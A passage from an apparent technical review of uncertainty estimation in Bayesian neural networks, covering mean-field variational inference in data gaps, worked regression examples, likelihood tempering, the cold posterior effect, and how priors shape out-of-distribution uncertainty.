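A good distribution in the mean-field family is useful only if training finds it. Foong and colleagues repeated the two-cluster test with up to ten hidden layers of 50 units. At every depth, the overconfidence ratio showed that the uncertainty band was too narrow in the gap and too wide at the data. HMC still agreed closely with the GP for two hidden layers, but it was too slow to converge for deeper networks, so the comparison there relies on the GP alone.

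To test whether the optimiser might have missed a better solution, they started a two-layer network from a good one. They generated data from the GP's own prior, trained the network for 50,000 steps to match the GP's mean and variance, and then shifted gradually to the ELBO over further training. After another 100,000 steps on the ELBO alone, the extra uncertainty in the gap had disappeared. The same happened with dropout. They conclude that the objective is at least partly the cause.

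The overpruning that Trippe and Turner described is a likely explanation. The tent stays at zero over the data only if its three slopes, three biases and three second-layer weights all have very narrow distributions. With τ = 0.01 and a prior standard deviation of 1, these distributions add at least 37 to the complexity cost, and the tent doesn't improve the fit because there are no data in the gap. Switching the tent off adds only 4.1, but it removes the part of the network that represents uncertainty in the gap.

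Farquhar and colleagues got a more encouraging result with deeper networks. They drew 750 points from each of two clusters along a sine curve, with noise of 0.05, and trained mean-field networks with 100 units per layer. The uncertainty band didn't widen in the gap at all with one hidden layer, but it clearly widened with three, though less than with HMC. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats this result and calls the three-layer network's gap uncertainty significant.

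### Why the two groups disagree

The two groups don't dispute each other's theorems, but they disagree about how much the one-layer result matters for the deeper networks people use, and they judge an approximation by different criteria. Foong and colleagues compare its predictions with those of the exact posterior under the same prior. Farquhar and colleagues compare Gaussian fits in weight space, as well as accuracy and likelihood on test data. An approximation can do well on test data and still be badly wrong in a gap, as mean-field inference was on the Naval data.

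Their priors differ too. Foong and colleagues reduce the prior variance of each weight as layers get wider, which keeps functions drawn from the prior moderate in size. They point out that with a standard normal prior on every weight, a network with four layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of around 1,000 at the origin. Farquhar and colleagues used a standard normal prior in their gap test. A similar calculation gives about 360 for three layers of 100 units, although the curve they fitted stays between −1 and 1. With such a prior, an uncertainty band that looks sensible may be far from the exact Bayesian answer.

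Foong and colleagues checked how much their result depended on the prior. With smaller prior variances, both approximations were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in deep networks.

The two studies also differ in tempering, which changes the balance between the data and the prior. Foong and colleagues maximised the ordinary ELBO, while Farquhar and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and used 65 for their gap test. If the temperature multiplies the complexity term, as it usually does, their 1,500 measurements counted for about as much as 23 would in the ordinary ELBO. They ran the test once and present it only as proof that a deep mean-field network can be uncertain in a gap. It does prove that, but it isn't evidence that the ordinary ELBO would produce the same band.

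Farquhar and colleagues have a stronger case when there are many inputs. For a general point in a box around the origin, the limit on the variance is the sum of the variances at all the corners, so it weakens quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs there are 1,024 corners, so if the variance is the same at each, the standard deviation inside the box could be 32 times that at a corner without breaking the limit. The theorem also concerns a classifier's scores, not its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues consider mean-field inference suitable for large problems, especially classification, and note that Foong and colleagues tested small networks on few data points. But on the Naval data, which have 14 inputs, the one-layer network failed as one would expect from the theorem, even though the limit is very loose.

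Tests by other researchers give mixed results. Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, fitted networks with three hidden layers of 100 units to three separate clusters. The mean-field and dropout uncertainty bands were about as wide between the clusters as within them, while an ensemble of ordinary networks became more uncertain in the gaps. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the coverage of mean-field ReLU networks generally improved as the number of hidden layers rose from one to six, but the data in that test had no gap. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) accepts the main point of each side, that mean-field distributions can be expressive and that they can struggle with in-between uncertainty.

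On the UCI gap splits, however, Antorán and colleagues found that mean-field networks ranked above dropout by log-likelihood. They tuned all settings, including depth, separately for each method. Their ranking weights every data set equally and does not reflect the size of the differences, so a method can rank well overall despite a failure as large as the one on Naval.

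## Why mean-field networks can be too uncertain inside the data and too certain outside

In Foong and colleagues' two-cluster test, the mean-field band was too narrow in the gap and somewhat too wide at the data. Both errors can occur even in a straight-line model, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A line measured between 4 and 6

Suppose the inputs of the 21 measurements in the straight-line example lie between 4 and 6 instead of between −1 and 1. The noise is still 0.1, and the slope and intercept still have standard normal priors. Mean-field inference gave the exact band when the inputs were centred on zero, but it no longer does, because the slope and intercept are now correlated in the exact posterior. The measurements determine the height of the line near x = 5, whereas the intercept is its height at x = 0. If the slope rises by 0.01, the intercept must fall by about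 0.05 to keep the line close to the data.

The inputs sum to 105 and their squares to 532.7, so the posterior precision matrix has diagonal entries of 532.7/0.01 + 1 = 53,271 for the slope and 21/0.01 + 1 = 2,101 for the intercept. Both off-diagonal entries are 105/0.01 = 10,500. Inverting this matrix gives the exact standard deviations, 0.035 for the slope and 0.178 for the intercept, with a correlation of −0.99. Mean-field inference uses the reciprocal of each diagonal entry as the variance, which gives standard deviations of only 0.0043 and 0.022.

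The table shows the standard deviation of the line's height, without noise.

| Input | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.049 |

At x = 5 the mean-field variance is about 0.00095, twice the exact 0.00048, with the slope and intercept each contributing about half. In the exact posterior, an error in the slope comes with an opposite error in the intercept, and the two largely cancel at x = 5. The mean-field posterior treats these errors as independent, so they can't cancel in this way. At x = 0 and x = 10 the errors in the exact posterior no longer cancel, so its band is wide. The mean-field band stays narrow there because the spread of each weight is too small.

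The mean-field variance is x²/53,271 + 1/2,101, which is smallest at x = 0 no matter where the data are, so the model is more certain there, four units beyond the edge of the data, than anywhere among the data. With noise included, its standard deviation at x = 0 is 0.102, barely above the 0.1 of maximum likelihood and about half the exact value of 0.205.

The mean-field band is too wide only between about 4.45 and 5.69. At 4 and 6, the ends of the training range, it is already too narrow.

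Subtracting 5 from every input would fix this example. But centring the inputs isn't enough in a network, because the last layer takes the outputs of hidden units as its inputs, and these are usually still correlated.

### Linear regression with any number of weights

Odgers and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in Bayesian linear regression with any number of weights P, if all the weights have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance s². Leaving out noise, they showed that:

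- averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact variance;
- averaged over inputs that point in all directions equally, it is at most as large;
- if one divides the mean-field variance by the exact variance along each eigenvector of the posterior covariance, the P ratios average exactly 1.

The eigenvectors are the directions in which the posterior has no correlations. In the example, one corresponds to the input x = 5.07, in the middle of the data, where the mean-field variance is 1.986 times the exact variance. The other corresponds to x = −0.20, far outside the data, where the ratio is 0.014. These ratios add up to P, the number of weights, so the mean-field variance along an eigenvector can be at most twice the exact variance with two weights, but up to a thousand times as large with a thousand weights.

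The proof starts from the variance of a single weight. Let δ_q be the exact posterior variance along eigenvector q, and let w_q be the share of the weight's direction along that eigenvector, with the shares summing to 1. The weight's exact variance is the weighted average, Σ w_q δ_q. Its mean-field variance is the weighted harmonic mean, 1/Σ(w_q/δ_q), which is never larger than the exact variance and depends mostly on the smallest δ_q.

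In the example, the two exact variances are 0.000018 and 0.033. The intercept lies 96% along the direction with the large variance, so the ordinary average is 0.032, but the other 4% lowers the harmonic mean to 0.00048. But a harmonic mean can't be smaller than the smallest of its values, so along the direction that the data determine best, the mean-field variance can be too large but never too small. With equal prior variances, this is also the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

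The result for the training inputs follows from a short formula. With N measurements, the average variance over the training inputs is

(σ²/N) × (P − V/s²),

where V is the sum of the variances of all the weights. The formula holds for both the exact and the mean-field posterior. Mean-field inference makes V too small, so it makes the average variance at the training inputs too large.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. In the example, the average mean-field variance over the training inputs is 0.000952, less than 2% above the exact value of 0.000937, but at x = 10 the mean-field variance is too small by a factor of nearly 14. The overestimate inside the data becomes serious only if there are many weights and the data determine few directions in weight space.

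### Many weights, few directions

Odgers and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which all P input variables always have the same value, so the data determine only one direction in weight space. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the exact posterior variance along that direction is 0.001. Each weight accounts for only 1/P of that direction, so its mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 999/P).

| Number of weights | Exact variance along the data | Mean-field variance along the data |
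|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

As P grows, the mean-field variance returns to the prior variance, as if there had been no measurements. This limit assumes that each variable shrinks as more are added, so that the input vectors keep the same length. If the variables kept their size, the data would still constrain every weight, but the independent errors of more and more weights would add up, and the band would again be much too wide.

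In a simulation of the extreme case with 1,024 weights, the mean-field prediction among the data was almost indistinguishable from the prior. A MAP estimate had a much better likelihood on new data from the same source, because the exact variance was close to zero and ignoring it, as MAP does, did less harm than replacing it with the prior variance. For inputs at right angles to the data, the mean-field band was too narrow with two weights but nearly right with 1,024, because the data don't constrain those directions and almost every weight had stayed at the prior.

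The effect also appears when the model can fit a curve. Odgers and colleagues fitted sinc(x), a wave that dies away on both sides, with a weighted sum of bump-shaped basis functions. With 16 basis functions, the mean-field band matched the exact one well. With 1,024, the exact band hardly changed, but the mean-field band was far too wide among the data.

They then used IVON, a training algorithm designed for large networks, to train two mean-field networks on data from a sine wave. Both networks had a depth of two, with widths of 16 and 512. Both fitted the curve reasonably well, but the wider network was much more uncertain where there were data. This agrees with the theory, but the plots don't include the exact posteriors, so they can't show how much of the extra uncertainty is an error. Odgers and colleagues present the comparison as preliminary evidence and suggest that mean-field networks'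 overestimate of uncertainty may explain why some richer weight distributions, such as VIKING, have done well.

### Wide networks that return to the prior

Mean-field inference gets only the variance wrong in linear regression, but in a network with hidden layers it can get the mean prediction wrong too. Coker and colleagues proved that as the width M grows, the best mean-field network's predictions converge to those of the prior, whatever the data are, even though the exact posterior of the same network still fits the data.

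Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, under these conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian with the same variance at every input.
- Every weight has a standard normal prior, and the sum over hidden units going into each layer is divided by √M, so functions drawn from the prior stay at a moderate size.
- The activation function φ is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and so does the sigmoid after subtracting a constant.
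- The data set stays the same as the network gets wider.

An output bias can still fit the average of the measured outputs, but everything else about the prediction returns to the prior.

For one hidden layer, the argument goes as follows:

1. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution, with a divergence of zero and an ELBO that stays bounded as the network gets wider. The best mean-field distribution must have an ELBO at least as high. The log-likelihood has a maximum, so the divergence of the best distribution can't exceed some constant K that doesn't depend on M.
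2. The divergence includes half the sum of the squared weight means. The squares of all the means therefore add up to at most 2K, however many weights there are.
3. With an odd activation, a hidden unit outputs zero on average if its incoming weights and bias have means of zero. For the network to predict anything but zero on average, both the incoming and the outgoing weights need nonzero means, and all of these have to fit within the limit of 2K.
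4. After dividing by √M, the mean prediction can be at most a constant times K/√M, which goes to zero.

With one input variable, the bound at x = 1 is 0.94K/√M. If K is 100, the bound allows a mean prediction of up to 9.4 with 100 hidden units and 0.094 with a million. At ordinary widths, it therefore rules out very little. It also gets weaker with more data, because K can grow in proportion to the number of measurements.

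Actual networks reverted to the prior mean sooner. When Coker and colleagues trained tanh networks on two points with outputs of −1 and 1, the mean prediction at widths above 1,000 was within about 0.01 of zero, the prior mean. On several other data sets, including two from the UCI repository, test error rose with width.

The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks because a ReLU unit's average output isn't zero. If its incoming weight and bias are standard normal, the average is 0.40 × √(1 + x²), which is 0.40 at x = 0 and 4.0 at x = 10. Giving each of the M output weights a mean of 1/√M makes the network predict this curve on average and adds only 0.5 to the divergence at any width. Coker and colleagues chose data close to such a curve and proved that the best mean-field ReLU network doesn't return to the prior for those data.

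*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, an earlier workshop paper by Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), had suggested from plots that ReLU networks also return to the prior. The counterexample shows that this isn't always true, but a very wide ReLU network still ended up close to the prior on the two-point data. On other data sets, the distance to the prior didn't always shrink with width, but wider networks tended to fit worse.

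### Giving the data more weight

If the divergence outweighs the data, one remedy is to multiply the divergence by a temperature T below 1, which is called likelihood tempering. Setting T to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every measurement ten times. A cold posterior instead raises the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T. With a Gaussian prior, setting T to 0.1 then also divides the prior variance by ten.

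For a single mean-field weight, tempering changes the formula for the spread to 1/τ² = 1/s² + c/T, where c measures how strongly the data constrain the weight. A cold posterior multiplies the original τ² by T. The two differ most for weights that the data don't constrain. The fixed unit max(0, x − 3) from the section on variational training contributed a standard deviation of 7 at x = 10, which tempering leaves unchanged because c is zero. A cold posterior with T = 0.1 reduces it to 2.2, even though the data contain no information about the unit's weight.

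Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, studied an even simpler family than mean-field, where all weights share one standard deviation. They fitted 20 noisy points on a sine curve with 1,024 random cosine features. If the prior variance and the scale of the features are both 1, the best shared variance under the ordinary ELBO is D/(D + N/σ²) for D features, N points and noise standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, this gives 0.34 for their 1,024 features and approaches the prior variance of 1 as more features are added. They multiplied the log-likelihood by D/N, which is equivalent to a temperature of N/D and makes the best variance 0.0099 for any number of features.

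In their test, Harvey and colleagues also learned the noise level and the scale. The ordinary ELBO gave a band that was much too wide. The reweighted objective matched the exact mean and variance well near the data, but its band was too narrow far away. They acknowledge this narrowness and attribute it to the simple family of distributions.

The same change raised the test accuracy of a pretrained image classifier from 28.6% with the ordinary ELBO to 87.3% with the reweighted one. The classifier had over a million weights and was fine-tuned on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The less accurate solution had the higher ordinary ELBO, so optimising the ordinary ELBO better wouldn't have helped.

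Reweighting can't always recover both the mean and the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analysed networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, letting T shrink as the width M grows. They proved that the best mean-field solution has at most one hidden unit with nonzero mean weights, so at most one unit contributes to the mean prediction, while all of them contribute to the variance. The mean and variance therefore respond to tempering at different rates.

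The table gives the limits for very wide networks at one test input in their simulation, with the constants chosen to match the exact posterior where possible.

| Temperature | Mean prediction | Variance without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ELBO) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/√M | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/M | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |

Lowering the temperature T enough to correct the variance moves the mean past the exact value to the least-squares fit, which ignores the prior. If T falls faster than 1/M, the variance disappears. Zhang and Randrianarisoa used training inputs with the same spread in every direction, so their result concerns the overall level of uncertainty, not how it differs between inside and outside the data.

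### The best temperature depends on the input

In linear regression, a cold posterior avoids this conflict because it leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the mean-field variance by the temperature T everywhere. In the shifted example, the temperature that would correct the band is 0.50 at x = 5, 13.6 at x = 10 and 67 at x = 0. Cooling to 0.50 corrects the band at x = 5 but reduces the standard deviation at x = 10 from 0.049 to 0.034, when it should be 0.179.

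Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in regression data sets from the UCI repository. They used 500 bump-shaped basis functions, which let them calculate both the exact and the mean-field posterior. They sorted each data set by one input variable, set aside part of its range to test unfamiliar inputs, and divided the rest at random into training data and ordinary test data. For each of 15 splits, they searched for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance.

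On every data set, the best temperature was below 1 for the training inputs and the ordinary test inputs. It was always higher for the part of the range left out of training, and often above 1, so the band there often had to widen. These temperatures measure agreement with the exact posterior under the same model, so they don't show which band would contain more of the true outcomes.

The gap test of Farquhar and colleagues, which used a temperature of 65, fits this pattern. Much of the practical work on variational networks has instead given the divergence less weight. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier papers that multiplied the divergence by values from 1/2 down to 0.00001 because this improved predictions.

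Choosing the temperature from data doesn't resolve the conflict if all the data come from the same range. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) fit the temperature and the weights together by maximum likelihood, stopping when the likelihood on validation data no longer improves. In regression with constant noise, their temperature only rescales the noise variance. The method takes much less computation than trying many temperatures, and it performed about as well on test data. But it can't detect that the band outside the training range has become too narrow.

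Cooling can still help with OOD inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that it made HMC's image predictions much more robust to noise in the test images. HMC samples from the posterior, so there was no mean-field error for cooling to correct. In reinforcement learning, where an agent's uncertainty helps it decide what to explore, *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that agents scored better at lower temperatures on a set of small video games. These scores depend on both the predictions and the exploration, so they don't show that the uncertainty was more accurate.

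### Other reasons why cooling helps

Wenzel and colleagues named the finding that temperatures below 1 improve predictions the cold posterior effect. They sampled the posteriors of an image classifier and a classifier of film reviews. At a temperature of 1, both did worse than the same networks with ordinary training. The image classifier's accuracy and likelihood improved markedly below 0.1, and its predictions were still better at 0.0001 than at 1. The review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Mean-field errors can't have caused the effect, because the experiments used sampling rather than a mean-field approximation.

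One explanation is data augmentation, which trains an image classifier on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. The copies provide extra evidence that the usual likelihood doesn't count, and cooling compensates for this. When Izmailov and colleagues turned augmentation off in the code of Wenzel and colleagues, the effect disappeared. Their HMC sampler had its best accuracy and likelihood on the film reviews at temperature 1. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) also reports that the effect nearly vanishes without augmentation.

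But augmentation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models with a valid likelihood for augmented data, and cooling the posterior still helped.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors assume too much noise in the labels. Labels in benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR are very reliable, so labeling the same image again would teach us little. Cooling the posterior can make the model better reflect this reliability. In Gaussian process regression, the posterior at any positive temperature is exactly the posterior under some other prior.

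The effect may have several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation here means selecting clear examples for a data set. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that there are multiple causes, which all seem to involve underfitting or overestimating the noise. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) considers the effect still not fully explained. Lower temperatures aren't always better, either. Ng and colleagues note that people who work with large networks on nearly noiseless data tend to prefer them, while statisticians with smaller, noisier data sets and simpler models often prefer high temperatures.

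*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect implies both underfitting and a wrong prior or likelihood. But mean-field networks can show the effect even when the prior and likelihood are right. Odgers and colleagues simulated data, without augmentation, from a model whose prior and noise level were exactly right. Cooling still improved predictions for new inputs like the training data, because the mean-field approximation had made the variance of those predictions too large.

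## What the prior decides where there are no data

The sections above used the exact posterior as the reference for judging approximations. Whether the exact posterior itself widens in the right places depends on the prior. This is easiest to see in a Gaussian process, whose prior is given by a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at two inputs before any measurements. After training, the variance at a new input x, without noise, is

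k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x),

where X holds the training inputs and K the kernel values between them. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the part that the measurements remove. If the output at x hardly correlates with the outputs at the training inputs, the second term is close to zero and the prior alone sets the band.

The table compares two kernels, given two measurements at −3 and 3 with a noise variance of 0.02. The RBF kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), depends only on the distance between the inputs. The ReLU kernel describes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, where the prior variance is 1 for each bias and 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer for each weight.

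| Input | RBF, prior standard deviation | RBF, posterior | ReLU, prior standard deviation | ReLU, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.18 | 2.34 |

Both posteriors are exact, and they agree at the data. With the RBF kernel, the band returns to the prior in the gap and beyond the edge of the data, because the measurements are too far away to affect it. With the ReLU kernel, the outputs at 3 and 10 have a correlation of 0.94, so the measurement at 3 removes most of the prior uncertainty at 10.

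The posterior variance of a GP can't exceed its prior variance, so in the small case the ReLU kernel could not give a standard deviation above 7.2 at x = 10, where the networks' error was 81. The RBF kernel would predict about 0 ± 1 where the true value is 100. This prediction correctly reflects that x = 10 is unlike the training data, but its error is 100 standard deviations.

### Weight variances and the size of the network

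People usually choose a variance for each of a network's weights rather than choosing a prior over functions directly. The architecture then turns the prior on the weights into a prior over functions, which can be extreme. Foong and colleagues warn that standard normal priors on four hidden layers of 50 units give the function a standard deviation of around 1,000 at the origin.

For ReLU units, the growth can be calculated layer by layer. At the origin, the input to a first-layer unit is its bias, which has a variance of 1. A ReLU halves the average square of its input, and each unit in the next layer adds up 50 of these outputs, so the variance becomes 1 + 50 × 1/2 = 26. Repeating the step gives 651, then 16,276, and then 406,901 at the output. The standard deviation there is about 640, the same order of magnitude as Foong and colleagues' figure. If the weight variance is instead 1 divided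 by the number of units in the previous layer, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.4.

Foong and colleagues say the larger value is orders of magnitude too large for normalised data. A band that widens dramatically may therefore be due only to the network's size.

Data inside the training range may not expose the problem. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, ran HMC on the same one-dimensional regression task with both kinds of prior. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

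### Does the exact posterior recognise unfamiliar inputs?

D'Angelo and Henning asked whether Bayesian networks are suited to detecting OOD inputs, even with exact inference. They counted an input as OOD if it is improbable under the distribution of the training inputs, which includes points in gaps between the training data as well as points outside their range. To avoid approximate inference, they used the GPs that networks become at infinite width.

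A Bayesian model won't necessarily detect that an input is outside its training range. Suppose its prior contains only two functions, which differ at every input. A few measurements are enough to identify the right one, and the model is then certain everywhere, even where there are no data. It can be uncertain far from the data only if its prior contains many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

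With an RBF kernel, high uncertainty means there are few training data nearby. The prior variance is the same at every input, and each training point reduces the variance only around itself, so the remaining uncertainty is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs. This interpretation doesn't hold for ReLU kernels, because their prior variance changes with the input and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between kernel values and distance.

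*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier workshop paper, describes the tests, which used two input variables. One data set had 20 points from two clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The other had 50 points on two concentric rings. On the rings, the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the centre and between the rings, but two-layer ReLU networks gave too little uncertainty there to flag outliers, both at infinite width and in HMC runs with 5 and 100 units per layer.

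These results show that the exact posterior of a ReLU network doesn't widen in every gap between clusters, although it did for the data Foong and colleagues used. When a mean-field band stays narrow in a gap, the exact band may be narrow there too.

Networks with other units come closer to the RBF kernel. In the two-cluster test, a network with cosine units behaved almost identically to it, as did a network with bump-shaped units when the inputs stayed near the origin. The prior places the centres of the bumps around the origin, so there are hardly any bumps far out and the uncertainty fades there. If the centres have a variance of 100 and the bumps a width of 1, the variance that the bumps contribute at a distance of 30 is only about 1% of its value at the origin. In regression, such a network becomes confident again far from the data.

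D'Angelo and Henning measured uncertainty by the disagreement between functions. They criticise the more common measure, predictive entropy, which is how spread out the averaged class probabilities are. Because the averaged prediction mixes noise with disagreement, a detector based on entropy could mistake a smudged but familiar digit for an unfamiliar input.

They also tried real images, using 1,000 training images of two digits and an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network assigned much higher uncertainty to some test digits than to some pictures of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing image, so the example shows that the two groups overlap but not that detection usually fails. For a broader check, they suggest generating inputs for which the model is confident and seeing whether these resemble the training data.

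A prior that is good for detecting inputs outside the training data can be worse for prediction. D'Angelo and Henning compared the RBF kernel with a periodic one on data with a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on test data (0.014 against 0.029, though with large variation) and a higher marginal likelihood. It was also confident outside the data, because it extends the pattern there. If the pattern does continue, that confidence is justified, and a wider uncertainty band would understate how well the model can predict.

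### When a constant input starts to vary

The prior can affect the width of the band, and it can also make the prediction itself less accurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the right answers stay the same. An example is a photograph that is pixelated but still recognisable. On pixelated images, an HMC network had an accuracy of 44% and a MAP network 69%, although HMC was more than five percentage points better on unaltered images.

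Pixels near the border of MNIST digits are zero (black) in every training image, so the first-layer weights that multiply them have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior of these weights is exactly their prior, whereas a MAP network sets them to zero.

Now suppose the pixel takes the value 10 at test time. Consider a ReLU unit whose other inputs add up to 1, and let the weight on this pixel have a standard normal prior. The MAP weight is zero, so the unit still outputs 1 in the MAP network. Under the posterior, the input to the unit has mean 1 and standard deviation 10, and the average output is 4.5 because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. Averaging over the weights therefore doesn't remove the pixel's effect, as it would in linear regression, where positive and negative values of the weight cancel and the posterior mean matches the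 MAP prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version. If all the training inputs lie in a plane, the weights keep their prior spread in the direction perpendicular to it. Two input features that always have the same value are enough, because the data then determine only the sum of their weights. If a corruption moves inputs out of the plane, the displacement is multiplied by random weights. Random noise moves inputs out of the plane more than shifting or rotating an image, and noise was among the corruptions that hurt HMC most. In a test on MNIST, noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the HMC network but hardly affected the MAP network. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

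The same thing happens when a small sample has no data in some directions. With 50 training digits, the MAP network was 66.4% accurate and HMC was 53.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, they were equally accurate.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
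| Random noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

Mean-field inference is a worse approximation than HMC, but it was much more robust to noise and brightness. When two inputs always match, it makes the spread of both their weights too small, as it did for the paired hidden units in the section on variational training. Here that error makes the predictions more robust, but it doesn't help with pixels that are always zero, because a mean-field distribution can match the prior on a single weight exactly.

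A network can be inaccurate without being overconfident if it gives its predictions low probability. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had better likelihood and calibration than the MAP network on average. But it was worse on both measures for the strongest pixelation and for one kind of noise, and under strong corruption it did much worse than an ensemble of ten MAP networks. Cooling the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

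As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior whose covariance for the first-layer weights is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. Under this prior, the weights have very little spread in directions where the inputs did not vary. The change improved accuracy on most corruptions and made the HMC network competitive with the ensemble, but the network remained behind MAP on images with altered contrast.

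Under the prior, a new direction in the inputs carries no information about the output. This is sensible when the new direction comes from speckles on a photograph, but may not be when it comes from an unfamiliar kind of object. If the network's output doesn't depend on the new direction, the network also can't become uncertain because of it. A single prior on the weights can't treat the two cases differently, since the training inputs are the same in both.

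### Asking for uncertainty at noisy inputs

Several methods state the prior in terms of outputs instead of weights. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add random noise to the training inputs and ask the network to be uncertain at the results. Their network has a distribution over the weights of the last layer that predicts the mean. Each training step does the following:

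1. Take a batch of training examples and compute the expected log-likelihood, as in Bayes by Backprop.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the inputs.
3. At the noisy inputs, compute the divergence between a wide Gaussian chosen by the user and the network's distribution over the mean.
4. Use this divergence in place of the usual one between the weights and their prior.

They centre the wide Gaussian on the original label so that the network becomes less certain without changing its prediction much. They compute the divergence with the wide Gaussian as the first argument, which penalises predictions that are too narrow far more than ones that are too wide. If the target standard deviation is 1 and the centres match, the divergence is 47 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 and 1.8 for one of 10. In early experiments, though, they found no significant difference when they reversed the arguments.

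The method relies on uncertainty near the boundary of the data spreading to everything farther out. In the small case, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost never move an input past 3, so the training objective would still have no term at x = 10. Hafner and colleagues used leaky ReLU units, which are also piecewise linear, so an uncertain slope at the boundary widens the band farther out. With features that level off, the band would stop widening.

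The first test of the noise contrastive prior was active learning on a sloping sine curve, where the network could request measurements only from two bands of inputs. The test set covered the rest of the curve, including the gap between the bands. Bayes by Backprop with the same random last layer had a root-mean-square error of 0.75 and an average negative log-likelihood of 10.3. An ordinary mean-variance network had 1.46 and 130 million. The noise contrastive prior improved on both networks by both measures and worked with a wide range of noise sizes.

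On flight delay records, the new prior also gave a better test likelihood when the network started with 10 labeled examples and chose more to label. With all 700,000 training examples, the advantage disappeared. Bayes by Backprop had a negative log-likelihood of 4.38 with or without the new prior, and its error was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without. The test flights came later than the training flights but were otherwise similar, so results on the full data set are weak evidence about uncertainty far outside the training range.

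### Variational inference with a prior over functions

A more ambitious approach replaces the weight prior in the ELBO with a GP prior over functions, so a user could specify smoothness or a repeating pattern directly. The objective is the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence between the network's distribution over functions and the GP. In principle, this divergence is the largest divergence between their distributions over outputs at any finite set of inputs.

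For most GP priors, that value is infinite. For example, every straight line satisfies f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) = 0, so this combination of heights has zero variance under any distribution over lines. A GP with an RBF kernel gives it a positive variance, and the penalty for zero spread is infinite, as it is in the complexity term for a single weight. A neural network has more weights than a line, but still a finite number, so with enough inputs there is always some combination of outputs that the weights can't vary.

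One solution is to restrict the prior over functions to one induced by a prior over the same network's weights, as *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) does. The divergence between the distributions over functions is then no larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, so it is finite. However, the user must again choose variances for the weights.

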